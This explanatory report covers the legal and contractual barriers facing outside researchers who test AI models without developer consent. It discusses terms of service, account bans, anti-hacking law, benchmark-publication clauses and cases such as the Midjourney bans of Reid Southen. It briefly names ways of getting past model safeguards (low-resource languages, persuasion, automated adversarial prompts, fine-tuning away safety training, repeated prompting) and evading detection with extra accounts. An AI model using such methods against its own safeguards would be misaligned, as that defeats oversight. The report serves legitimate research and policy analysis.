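# Legal and Terms-of-Service Barriers to Independent AI Evaluation Without Developer Consent

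## What it means to test an AI model without its developer's consent

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people who do not work for the companies that built them. Some of it happens at a company's request, but academics, journalists and artists also open ordinary accounts, question a model and publish what they find without asking permission. These testers depend on the company they are testing, because it wrote the contract, controls the account and may be able to sue them under anti-hacking laws.

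### The basic terms

The developer is the company that trains an AI model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input (a prompt) into an output such as text or an image. A model is deployed once people outside the company can use it. Most of the best-known models are also hosted, meaning they run on machines the developer controls and users reach them over the internet. Ordinary users do this through a website or an app, while programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts and collect the replies, usually for a fee. Both routes normally require an account, so the developer can tell which customer sent which prompt.

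Opening an account means accepting the terms of service, which are a contract. The terms normally also bind the user to a usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by 23 researchers for protecting outside testers, explains that a breach of the usage policy is also a breach of the terms, and that the developer can respond by closing the account or going to court. It adds that usage policies generally forbid more than the law does.

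Evaluation covers any systematic attempt to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Much of it is mild, such as running a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule), which looks much like ordinary use. Red teaming is more aggressive because the tester deliberately tries to make the system fail or produce forbidden output. In computer security, a red team was a group authorized to imitate an attacker. AI researchers use the term more loosely, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who may or may not have the developer's explicit consent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers have found jailbreaks by writing in languages with little training data, imitating human persuasion, and searching automatically for adversarial prompts. A successful jailbreak is a research result, but in most cases it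 also breaches the usage policy.

### Uninvited and invited evaluation

In an uninvited evaluation, outsiders test a deployed model without a commission or specific permission from its developer. In an invited evaluation, the developer has selected or contracted the outside testers, or admitted them to an access program. The distinction depends on permission and has little to do with the testers' skill, their methods or how critical their results are.

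In a commissioned audit, permission is explicit and usually written down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators working inside a developer, expects an agreement to specify what they may see, how they must handle it, how they stay independent and what legal protection they have. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that outside evaluations of the leading developers typically happen when the developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work. In both cases, the developer controls the terms.

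Testing through a researcher access program has the developer's consent, because the developer chooses whom to admit. Such programs are easier to mistake for uninvited work, since the researcher often proposes the topic and the developer supplies only free credits or deeper access to the model. Longpre and colleagues found that these programs often do not notify applicants of a rejection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computing power, money and model access that an evaluation runs on. It treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can take them back.

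When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, a researcher can test the model on a private machine. The developer does not watch the test and there is no account to close, which Longpre and colleagues give as the reason Llama models are popular among red teamers. A licence still imposes contractual obligations on the researcher. The researcher also has a fixed copy to use as a reference, which no outsider can make for a model whose weights the developer keeps private. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, announced an index of how faithfully various hosting companies run open models. It installed the official weights itself and measured each hosted version against them.

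A paying customer who publishes a benchmark score is the borderline case. Suppose the customer buys API access, sends a standard set of exam questions, marks the answers and posts the result. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* describes large-scale testing of roughly this kind, which covers both proprietary and open models and is meant to measure the performance customers experience. The developer may appear to have consented, since the customer has paid for access, sent innocuous prompts and bypassed no safeguard.

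The developer has agreed only to answer this customer's prompts under its terms of service, not to have its model measured or the results published. If the terms do not mention benchmarking, the customer probably breaches nothing. If they restrict it, the same conduct becomes a breach, even though each request on its own was an ordinary purchase. A developer may well tolerate the testing and quote a good score in its advertising, but it can withdraw that tolerance after the first bad score. Unlike a tester with specific permission, the customer then has no promise to point to beyond the standard terms.

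### Why hosted models are harder to test than earlier products

A consumer magazine that wants to test a kettle buys one in a shop. The manufacturer does not know which kettle was bought, cannot change it afterwards and learns of the test when the article appears. Online services were already harder for outsiders to scrutinise, but anyone could query a search engine without an account and read posts on many social media platforms. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of hosted AI models generally need accounts, and that only the user and the company can see each conversation. An outsider therefore cannot study a model by observing what it tells other people, and must become a user to generate the evidence.

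When evaluators test a model on the developer's own machines, the developer can record their prompts, link them to an account, slow them down or refuse them. It can also change the model during the test.

*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health information to different people. The researchers built simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires on attitudes to vaccination and reproduction into long conversations. They looked in particular for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with what the user already believes. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing. The researchers could not tell which facts about a user the products used, or reliably reset a session, and the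 models changed without version numbers that would let anyone repeat the work. Switching to the API would have made the test easier to standardize but might have missed the personalization they wanted to study, which may happen only in the consumer product.

Of the five barriers the paper describes, only the restrictions on large-scale testing are mainly a matter of consent. Two come from missing information about personalization and versions, which a developer could also withhold from a tester it had invited. The other two, writing prompts that elicit sycophancy and deciding which differences matter, are difficult for any evaluator. The paper reports obstacles and does not measure a rate of sycophancy, so it is better evidence of how hard this testing is than of how the chatbots behave.

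### Contract, accounts and statute

The contractual barrier is the terms of service. The company that offers them, normally the developer, can invoke them against anyone who accepted them. Breach of contract is generally a civil matter, so a researcher who breaches the terms risks a demand to stop, a lawsuit and perhaps damages and legal fees, but not a criminal record. Even an unlikely lawsuit can worry a graduate student or freelance journalist who has no legal department.

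A developer can suspend a researcher's account on its own judgment, without going to court. The researcher then cannot finish the test or check a disputed result. Losing the account can also disrupt unrelated work, because many researchers use the same account for it. Suspension takes the least effort of any of these barriers, and it is probably the one most likely to matter to a researcher who has only broken a usage policy.

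Statutes carry the heaviest possible penalties of any barrier. In the United States, two laws are at issue. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, depends on whether someone had authorization to use a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumvention, which means bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer can sue under either law, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for some violations even if the developer has promised not to sue. How far these laws apply to someone who only types prompts into a lawfully opened account is disputed.

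Some legal risks would remain even with the developer's consent. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly getting a model to generate certain kinds of content, especially images or video, can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red teaming.

### The case for testing without consent

Most of the argument for uninvited testing rests on a conflict of interest. A developer that chooses its evaluators can choose friendly ones, and evaluators who want to be hired again have a reason to go easy on the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that, without protective terms, evaluators may soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading developers, treats retaliation for critical findings as a concern for both auditors and independent researchers.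 Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that some developers limited what evaluators could see and gave them very little time. They also report early disputes over publication even under the embedded-evaluator arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

These are mostly arguments about incentives. They show why an invited evaluator might hold back, but they do not measure how often this has happened. Some of the people making them also have a stake in the answer. The Kalkar paper has four authors, all affiliated with a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and the safe harbor proposal's 23 authors wrote as researchers who test models themselves. Still, the incentive to hold back is familiar, and an evaluator the developer did not pick is at least free of the part that comes from being picked.

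Being uninvited does not make a tester independent in every sense, however. Adan and colleagues say independent evaluation requires freedom to judge and publish without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going. An uninvited tester starts with much of that freedom but can suddenly lose the other two. A commissioned auditor tends to have more secure access and continuity but less freedom.

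Another reason is timing. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on reporting faults in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their products, particularly once customers use them in settings nobody anticipated during development. The earlier safe harbor paper lists flaws that outside researchers found after release, including safeguards that failed in less common languages and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customization service. An audit before release can also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model needs to be reviewed again when the developer deploys an updated one.

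The point about timing alone supports testing after release by anybody, and a developer could address it by inviting more people later. It becomes an argument for uninvited testing because developers invite someone to look for a problem only if they suspect it or are at least willing to hear about it. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the people who proposed the safe harbor wrote that only a relatively small group of researchers, chosen by the companies, had legal authorization to evaluate the risks of deployed models. Such a group will not try everything that a wider public would.

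### The case for developer control

The developer's best argument for restricting testing is that a tester and an attacker can send the same inputs. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon and someone who wants to know whether the model would give them may type identical words, and the developer can't see their motives. If claiming to do research were enough to lift the restrictions, attackers would claim it too. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" acknowledges that telling the two apart is the main difficulty in protecting researchers' accounts, but argues that independent reviewers could do it. Publishing a jailbreak after the test also creates a risk, because anyone who reads it can use it until the developer fixes the fault.

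They reply that bans restrain the wrong people. Attackers ignore the terms of service while university researchers obey them, so a ban can leave attackers exploring weaknesses that honest testers avoid. This seems right about contracts and lawsuits, which mainly deter people who can be found and have something to lose. It is less convincing about blocking suspicious accounts, which can stop an attack in progress. A developer that waited to establish the user's motive would sometimes act too late.

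The argument from identical inputs also justifies only some of the powers developers hold. It gives them good reason to watch for dangerous requests, and probably to suspend an account while someone checks, but hardly any reason to stop a customer from publishing an ordinary benchmark score, since the prompts would be of no use to an attacker.

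## Contract terms that restrict testing and publication

OpenAI's terms expressly permit benchmarking and Anthropic's usage policy does not mention it, but both companies forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards without permission. The rules are spread over several documents, and some restrict work that would not help an attacker.

Someone who opens a ChatGPT account in the United States accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026. These terms also bind the user to OpenAI's usage policies, service terms for particular features, and a sharing and publication policy. API customers sign a separate agreement. For Google, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found separate terms for the Gemini API and for Google's APIs in general, plus a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and had trouble telling which applied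 to what.

### Asking for forbidden content

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 200 questions asking for methods of suicide, to measure how often it refuses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective 12 November 2026, lists "soliciting methods" as an example of forbidden conduct. On a literal reading, each question is a breach, even if Anthropic's model, Claude, refuses every one. Anthropic also forbids users to create false health information, so a test of whether Claude will write vaccine misinformation becomes a breach when Claude complies.

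OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide. A researcher who counts refusals does neither, but the same list bans "unsolicited safety testing", which seems to describe her project. OpenAI does not define the phrase. It could mean using ChatGPT to probe somebody else's software without permission, since the list also bans breaking into other people's systems. But the next entry, "circumventing our safeguards", suggests that the phrase covers tests of OpenAI's own models, and a cautious university lawyer would probably read it that way.

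OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, already banned unsolicited safety testing. The 2026 revision added a sentence that lets customers use the models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". That sentence is in a passage about training other models, is subject to the limits set there, and does not lift the ban. A mathematics benchmark is therefore clearly acceptable. But a benchmark that counts how often the model complies with dangerous requests is both an evaluation and a safety test, and OpenAI does not say whether the permission or the ban applies.

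OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, sometimes with written terms, but a researcher who obtains one is then working with OpenAI's consent. Google's written policy is more open. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Google decides when to make them, so a researcher who cites this provision can't be sure of receiving an exception.

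### Bypassing safeguards

Contract terms restrict jailbreak research most explicitly. Anthropic forbids users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails, including by instructing the model to produce harmful output, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". OpenAI's users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The same ban appears in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and in the agreement that OpenAI has used for business and API customers, so researchers cannot avoid it by switching from the chatbot to the API. People who use xAI's model Grok through the social network X are also subject to X's terms. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the 2026 version treats jailbreaking as misuse of the service.

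Anthropic's October 2026 revision raised the question of whether researchers had gained an exemption. Press coverage focused on a new rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that the rule does not apply to "model testing and research", and Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports the same.

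Anthropic's stated exemption for research applies only to the rule against abuse, not to jailbreaks. The policy itself does not include the exemption, so a researcher relying on its text would have to depend on the word "needless" in the abuse rule. The rule against bypassing guardrails is in a different part of the policy and does not mention research. On this wording, a researcher needs permission to jailbreak Claude, even for a study.

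Anthropic protects some security research elsewhere in the policy, but the protection applies only to the section on compromising computer systems. It covers work on systems that the researcher owns or operates, work the system's owner has authorized, and work within the scope of an authorized bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or disclosure policy. Applicants to Anthropic's verification programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences can also get access with adjusted safeguards. These provisions are of little use to an evaluator who doesn't want to depend on Anthropic's permission.

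### Automated queries, extra accounts and bans

Evaluators need a script to run a benchmark of several thousand questions. Developers generally sell API access for this and restrict scripts in their consumer products. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, forbid access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users not to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Midjourney, which makes an image generator, barred automated tools altogether in its 2024 terms.

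This is a minor inconvenience for most capability benchmarks, because the tester can pay for the API. It matters more when the consumer product is being studied. The researchers who tested chatbots' health information needed many long conversations with the product. They could have typed them by hand, but their sample would have been much smaller.

Such a study may also need many accounts, since each simulated person should have a separate history. Anthropic forbids automated account creation and forbids users to create multiple accounts "to avoid detection". Like a restaurant critic who books under another name, an auditor would prefer that the company not recognize her. A developer could easily describe that as avoiding detection, though she could reply that she is not hiding any misconduct.

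A banned user may not return through a different account. Anthropic also forbids giving a banned person access, so a colleague who lends a banned researcher an account breaches the policy too. OpenAI forbids account sharing in general. These rules are useful against fraudsters, but they apply equally to a researcher banned over a test.

### Reverse engineering and reuse of outputs

Reverse engineering means working out how a product is built by examining it. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover "the source code or underlying components" of its services, including its models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Both make an exception where the law does not allow such a restriction. Asking a model exam questions would hardly count as reverse engineering, but estimating its size from its responses might, as might getting it to reveal the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's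 first message.

OpenAI's 2026 usage policies also forbid attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by reverse engineering or by circumventing safeguards. This presumably means the reasoning that some models produce before they answer, which OpenAI does not show in full. Researchers have good reason to want it, because comparing it with the answer can reveal whether the model's explanation of itself is accurate. The ban applies to them if they use these methods to get it.

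OpenAI's rule against training competing models can affect evaluators who publish model outputs, even though most of them are not building a competitor. The rule forbids using OpenAI's models or their outputs to supply training material for substitutes, including when "outputs from product use or evaluation" are later supplied for that purpose. If an evaluator posts 10,000 ChatGPT answers so that others can check her marking, a competitor could download the file and train on it. It is unclear whether posting the answers would count as supplying them. She could avoid the problem by publishing only the scores, but then nobody could check them.

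Contract terms can also restrict a team that trains a small model to mark answers automatically. Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without authorization, even if the model would not compete with Claude. OpenAI's *Business terms* have let customers build classifiers from outputs, as long as they do not distribute the classifiers. Under those terms, the team could use its marking model but not share it with people who want to replicate the work.

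Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 also barred researchers from using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. Meta relaxed that rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

### Models as research instruments

Researchers also use models as tools, for instance to sort social media posts by mood, and the terms affect that work too. Davidson and colleagues studied the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and added any clauses that appeared only in the other companies' terms. They then sorted the clauses into 15 broad categories.

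Anthropic had rules in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. The ranking partly reflects the method, since the researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. It is also a weak measure of strictness, because one vague sentence counts as much as a page of detailed rules. All five companies had some rule on platform abuse, and these rules often covered breaching guardrails and getting around bans.

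For security research, most of the difficulties involved OpenAI. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no link for requesting approval. They warn that this could rule out OpenAI's models for projects with military or security funding. They also argue that OpenAI's ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime would prevent work on the online warning signs of terrorism. This claim seems too strong, because the ban covers only predictions based solely on personal traits or profiling. But a research team could not be sure that OpenAI would read "profiling" as narrowly as the team did. OpenAI's November 2026 policy keeps both restrictions and extends the approval requirement to law enforcement.

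Social research can conflict with terms that restrict inferences about people. Anthropic forbids building systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and restricts inferences about emotion at work and in education. Read literally, these rules cover much ordinary research on personality, loneliness or political attitudes, although the companies probably had surveillance in mind.

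Some psychology experiments require deception. A study might compare how people respond to a chatbot and to a human without telling them which is which. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restrict impersonating humans. An ethics committee can approve such an experiment, with an explanation to the participants afterwards, but its approval does not change the contract.

Davidson and colleagues propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms that would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight. They suggest modelling it on existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets. The addendum would suit university psychologists well but help journalists and artists less, because they usually have no ethics committee. The proposal does not settle who would decide whether a project was genuine, and it depends on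 developers adopting the addendum.

The researchers acknowledge that their study is a snapshot of five companies' documents and that interviews with affected researchers would help validate it. Without those interviews, the study can't show how many people have changed or abandoned projects because of these clauses, or whether the companies enforce them against academics. A strict clause may have no practical effect if nobody enforces it, but it may also deter people who have never asked how the company would apply it.

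### What a breach leads to

The quickest consequence is losing access. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the terms or that the use could cause harm. The user can appeal. Anthropic can act as soon as it suspects a violation, with measures that range from a warning to termination.

A developer can also bring a contract claim. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, both sides must first try to settle a dispute informally for 60 days. Most unresolved disputes then go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. The arbitration requirement doesn't cover requests for an injunction (a court order to stop) against "unauthorized use or abuse" of the services, so OpenAI could ask a court to halt a test without arbitrating first.

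A developer would find it harder to recover money from a researcher. Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been had the other side kept its promise. If a researcher sends 5,000 forbidden prompts through the API, the developer still receives its usual fee. It might claim the cost of staff time spent investigating her. Any large loss would come later, when customers read the results and went elsewhere, and the developer would have to show that the breach caused it. A customer who leaves because a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is reacting to the chatbot's faults, however the researcher discovered them. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, allows contract damages only if their nature and origin are clearly ascertainable.

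The contracts still shift some of the risk onto users. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover losses, including reasonable legal fees, that arise from an actual or alleged breach. Courts often read such clauses as covering only claims by third parties, so Anthropic probably could not use this one to recover the cost of suing its own customer. OpenAI asks for a comparable promise only from businesses and organizations, which might include universities, and limits it to third-party claims.

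OpenAI also limits what it would owe a user to the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The terms set no such limit on what a user might owe OpenAI. If OpenAI closed a researcher's account by mistake, the researcher could lose months of work and recover only the price of a subscription.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In the best-known lawsuit of this kind, X Corp., the company behind the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in federal court in California in July 2023. CCDH, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate speech and misinformation, had published critical reports about the network after Elon Musk bought it. X alleged that CCDH had broken the terms of service by scraping posts (collecting them automatically) and had obtained further data through someone else's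 login to a commercial monitoring service. X said that advertisers had left as a result and that it had lost tens of millions of dollars.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X had asked for the money it lost because advertisers believed CCDH's reports, presenting this as damage from scraping. It had not sued for defamation, which would have required proving the reports false. The judge did not allow X to recover those losses through a contract claim. He also struck the state-law claims using California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants end certain lawsuits over public speech early and recover their legal fees. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals.

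An AI developer that sued over a critical evaluation and sought damages for lost sales would face much the same objection. The decision is encouraging for evaluators, but it came from a trial judge, so it does not bind other courts, and it did not establish a right to scrape. A developer could avoid the weakest part of X's case by asking only for an order to stop, or for the cost of dealing with the queries. Davidson and colleagues report that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou, China, where a defendant could not count on California's statute. Although CCDH won, it had to hire lawyers and spend about eight months defending itself.

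### Whether a contract can forbid publication

Software companies have tried to control the publication of test results for decades. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle later added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its approval. Other database companies copied the term, and people in the industry still call such terms DeWitt clauses.

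New York State sued Network Associates, which then sold McAfee antivirus software, over a similar restriction. The company told customers on its disks and website not to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. After the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall, the company invoked the restriction and demanded a retraction. In 2003 a New York trial court ordered it to stop using the wording. The court found the notice deceptive, partly because the phrase "rules and regulations" suggested that an outside authority had imposed the restriction. The judge did not hold that every benchmark ban is invalid, so a company that stated its ban openly in the contract could have argued that the ruling did not apply.

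The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 applies to form contracts, whose standard terms a seller imposes without a real chance to negotiate. It voids any provision in such a contract that prohibits or restricts a customer's review of the seller's goods, services or conduct, or imposes a penalty for one. The Act's definition of a review includes a "performance assessment" or similar analysis, which fairly describes a benchmark report. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the Act. It does not expressly give reviewers a right to sue, but a reviewer who is sued can argue that the provision is void.

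The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not ban publishing benchmarks outright, but some of their provisions could still affect publication. Anthropic forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to detriment "of any type, including reputational harms", which accurate criticism can cause. If Anthropic used this clause against an individual customer's published review, the customer would have a strong defense under the Act.

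OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026) forbid users from distributing ChatGPT's voice output as a standalone recording. A researcher who finds that the voice mishandles certain names or accents could describe the fault, but might breach the terms by posting clips that demonstrate it. She could argue that the clips are part of her review, but OpenAI could reply that the rule concerns the reuse of recordings and does not restrict reviews.

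The Act has gaps for AI evaluators. It protects an "individual" who is a party to the contract, so it probably does not help a university or benchmarking company that holds the account in its own name. It covers contracts used in selling or leasing goods or services, so it is unclear whether it applies to free chatbot accounts. Sellers can still sue for defamation and forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which a developer might claim includes a model's hidden instructions.

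The Act protects the publication of a review, but a contract can still restrict the testing behind it. Suppose a graduate student with a paid personal account jailbreaks a chatbot and publishes an accurate description of how she did it. The developer could not enforce a clause that forbade her to publish, but it could still enforce a separate ban on bypassing safeguards, close her account and claim any damages it could prove. If she had instead run an ordinary mathematics benchmark through an API account in her own name, she would not have breached that ban, and the Act would protect her right to publish a bad score.

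## Account suspension and its effects on research

In an account suspension, the developer withdraws a user's access temporarily or permanently. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can examine only one case closely.

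### How a suspension happens

Developers usually first detect a user's activity through software filters, which check prompts as they arrive and answers before they go out. The developer can then block a prompt, withhold an answer or limit how many requests an account may send. Researchers have met all of these obstacles, as well as losing their accounts, according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum to the US Copyright Office from a coalition of technology and security companies and a group of academics. Testers often can't tell which obstacle they have hit. Longpre and colleagues point out that a refusal may come from a filter, the model itself or the website around it.

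A developer may also react to an account's pattern of activity. NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* reproduces a 30 November 2026 statement in which Google describes automated systems that look for signs of a hijacked account. A researcher who sends 5,000 benchmark questions overnight from a rented server might trigger such a system, even if every question is harmless.

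Google says it warns people before disabling an AI service for violating its usage policies. Midjourney gave no warning in the one well-documented research case, according to Longpre and colleagues.

A suspended user cannot log in, and her scripts stop receiving replies. She may also lose the evidence she has already gathered if she has not saved copies elsewhere, because the conversations or images are stored on the developer's machines.

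Developers also enforce rules against suspended users returning through new accounts. Longpre and colleagues mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses. If a laboratory pays for all its accounts with one card, such a ban could lock out researchers who weren't involved in the test. Identity checks make returning even harder. Google often restores a locked account once the user enters a code sent by text message, which is quick for an honest user but ties the account to a phone number. In 2025 OpenAI began asking API customers for a government ID before giving them access to some of its newer models, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

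The last step is an appeal, if the developer offers one. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, recorded that OpenAI added an appeal mechanism for suspended accounts in November 2023. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers a few months later, they found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing the policy. Google now takes appeals, but SlashGear's *You Can Get Banned From Google* reports that users get only two attempts for certain violations.

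It is hard for researchers to appeal a suspension when they don't know why the account was suspended. A researcher who has sent several thousand prompts has to guess which one led to the suspension, and if she guesses wrong, she may reveal another violation that the developer had not noticed.

### Why suspension needs no court

Developers run their models on their own machines, so they can cut off a researcher's access. Their terms reserve the right to do so, sometimes in very broad language. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (effective 27 May 2026) allow it to ban a user "at any time, and for any reason".

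A developer that sues a researcher must prove a breach and usually a loss, but it can suspend her account without proving anything. She must then persuade the developer to change its mind or bring a case herself. Under Midjourney's terms, that case would go to arbitration, where each side pays its own lawyers whatever the result. Midjourney also caps what it would owe her at a year's fees, much as OpenAI does, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that amount.

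Because researchers often use one account for everything, a suspension also interrupts work that the developer had no complaint about. Longpre and colleagues think this risk may dissuade many researchers from safety testing altogether. Suspensions are especially damaging to studies that follow a model over time, because researchers who miss several months of data cannot collect it later if the developer has replaced the model.

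Facebook's action against New York University's Ad Observatory in 2021 is the clearest example of this wider damage, although it involved a social network rather than an AI model. The team had built a browser extension that let volunteers donate copies of the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's stated reasons for targeting them. In October 2020 Facebook told the team to stop, objecting that the extension collected data without authorization. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts, pages and apps. It also cut off their access to its political ad library and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, neither of which depended on the extension.

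Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost data as a result, including people working on vaccine misinformation. Facebook first suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research, and Facebook conceded that the order had not forced the suspensions. Its concern about privacy may still have been genuine. The correction did not restore the accounts, because Facebook could close them without the FTC's authority.

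### Midjourney and Reid Southen

Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023 he tried an early release of Midjourney's version 6 image generator and found that it could produce an image very close to a well-known still from *Joker*. He posted his results on X. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, then joined him for further experiments. They reported these in January 2024 in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in an article that also argues for stricter treatment of AI companies.

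In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen began with short prompts that named a film, and Midjourney returned images nearly identical to shots from it. To test whether a user could copy a film by accident, they next wrote prompts that named neither the film nor the character, and still got Darth Vader, the Mandalorian and various video game heroes. Finally, they tried to obtain whole film frames without asking for any particular film, and the one-word prompt "screencap" produced them.

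In two weeks they collected hundreds of recognizable characters. They call such results existence proofs, which show that something can happen, and they didn't measure how often an ordinary prompt produces a copy. This was enough for their purpose, because a customer who had never mentioned *Star Wars* could still end up publishing a picture that infringed its copyright, and the company had not disclosed what it trained on. They found similar behaviour in OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In *The potential GenAI copyright infringement*, Marcus adds that a journalist at Tom's Hardware broadly replicated the findings.

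Marcus says in *An artist fights back and Midjourney* that Midjourney banned Southen and wiped his history before the day was out. Southen opened a second account, reported more results from it and lost that one too. He then created two more to finish the project, and Midjourney banned both. It refunded none of the subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues say that the cost of such suspensions quickly reaches hundreds of dollars, a noticeable expense for a freelance artist, though hardly for a company.

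Marcus calls the first ban retaliation, and the timing supports him. But Midjourney may also have acted because Southen's prompts produced images that could get it sued. A company might reasonably cut off an account that generated such images in quantity, whatever its owner had posted on X. For the later accounts, Midjourney could also cite his return after a ban. It gave Southen no reason, so nobody outside the company can say why it banned him. A developer that suspends an account within hours of bad publicity and explains nothing will look vindictive, even if it had a legitimate reason.

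Midjourney then changed its terms, on 23 December 2023 according to Open Terms Archive's *Memo copywriting*. The new clause forbade users to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property and threatened legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen thought it might discourage or even preclude tests like theirs. Whether it covers such tests is debatable, since someone who types "screencap" to see what comes back is trying to learn whether the product infringes, not trying to infringe, but a cautious tester would still have to worry about it.

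Accounts of this change often quote the wrong passage, one that was probably older than Southen's tests. It warned that if a user's infringement cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You". The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money* (2023) presents the passage as new, and the Hacking Policy Council's memorandum to the Copyright Office repeats this. But according to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, the earlier terms already mentioned legal action where infringement caused Midjourney a financial loss, which is the subject of the passage. The 2026 terms no longer contain the passage, but they keep the December 2023 clause and limit each person to one account.

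Southen completed the work despite the suspensions and published it in a widely read magazine, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over very similar images. He was able to finish because he was willing to keep opening and paying for new accounts. A university researcher might not get permission to do that, and whether anti-hacking law allows it is a separate question.

### Telling research from misuse

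An earlier Midjourney ban is harder to classify. In 2023 a video editor named Brown used the service to make fake pictures of politicians, including one that purported to show Bernie Sanders cheating on his wife. Dataconomy's *Midjourney bans a video editor over deepfake esque content* (2023) reports that he meant the pictures to make a point, and quotes him as saying that creative prompting or repeated requests would get around the safeguards. That is a finding about the model, and an accurate description of the method would be useful to others. But Brown also circulated realistic fakes of real people, which is the harm the safeguards exist to prevent. A careful evaluator would probably have kept the pictures private or clearly labeled them as fake.

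In three episodes from late 2026, people were using AI products for their own work. As far as the published accounts show, none of them was evaluating a model. The episodes are still informative because the developers had to judge the users' purposes from much the same evidence that an evaluator leaves.

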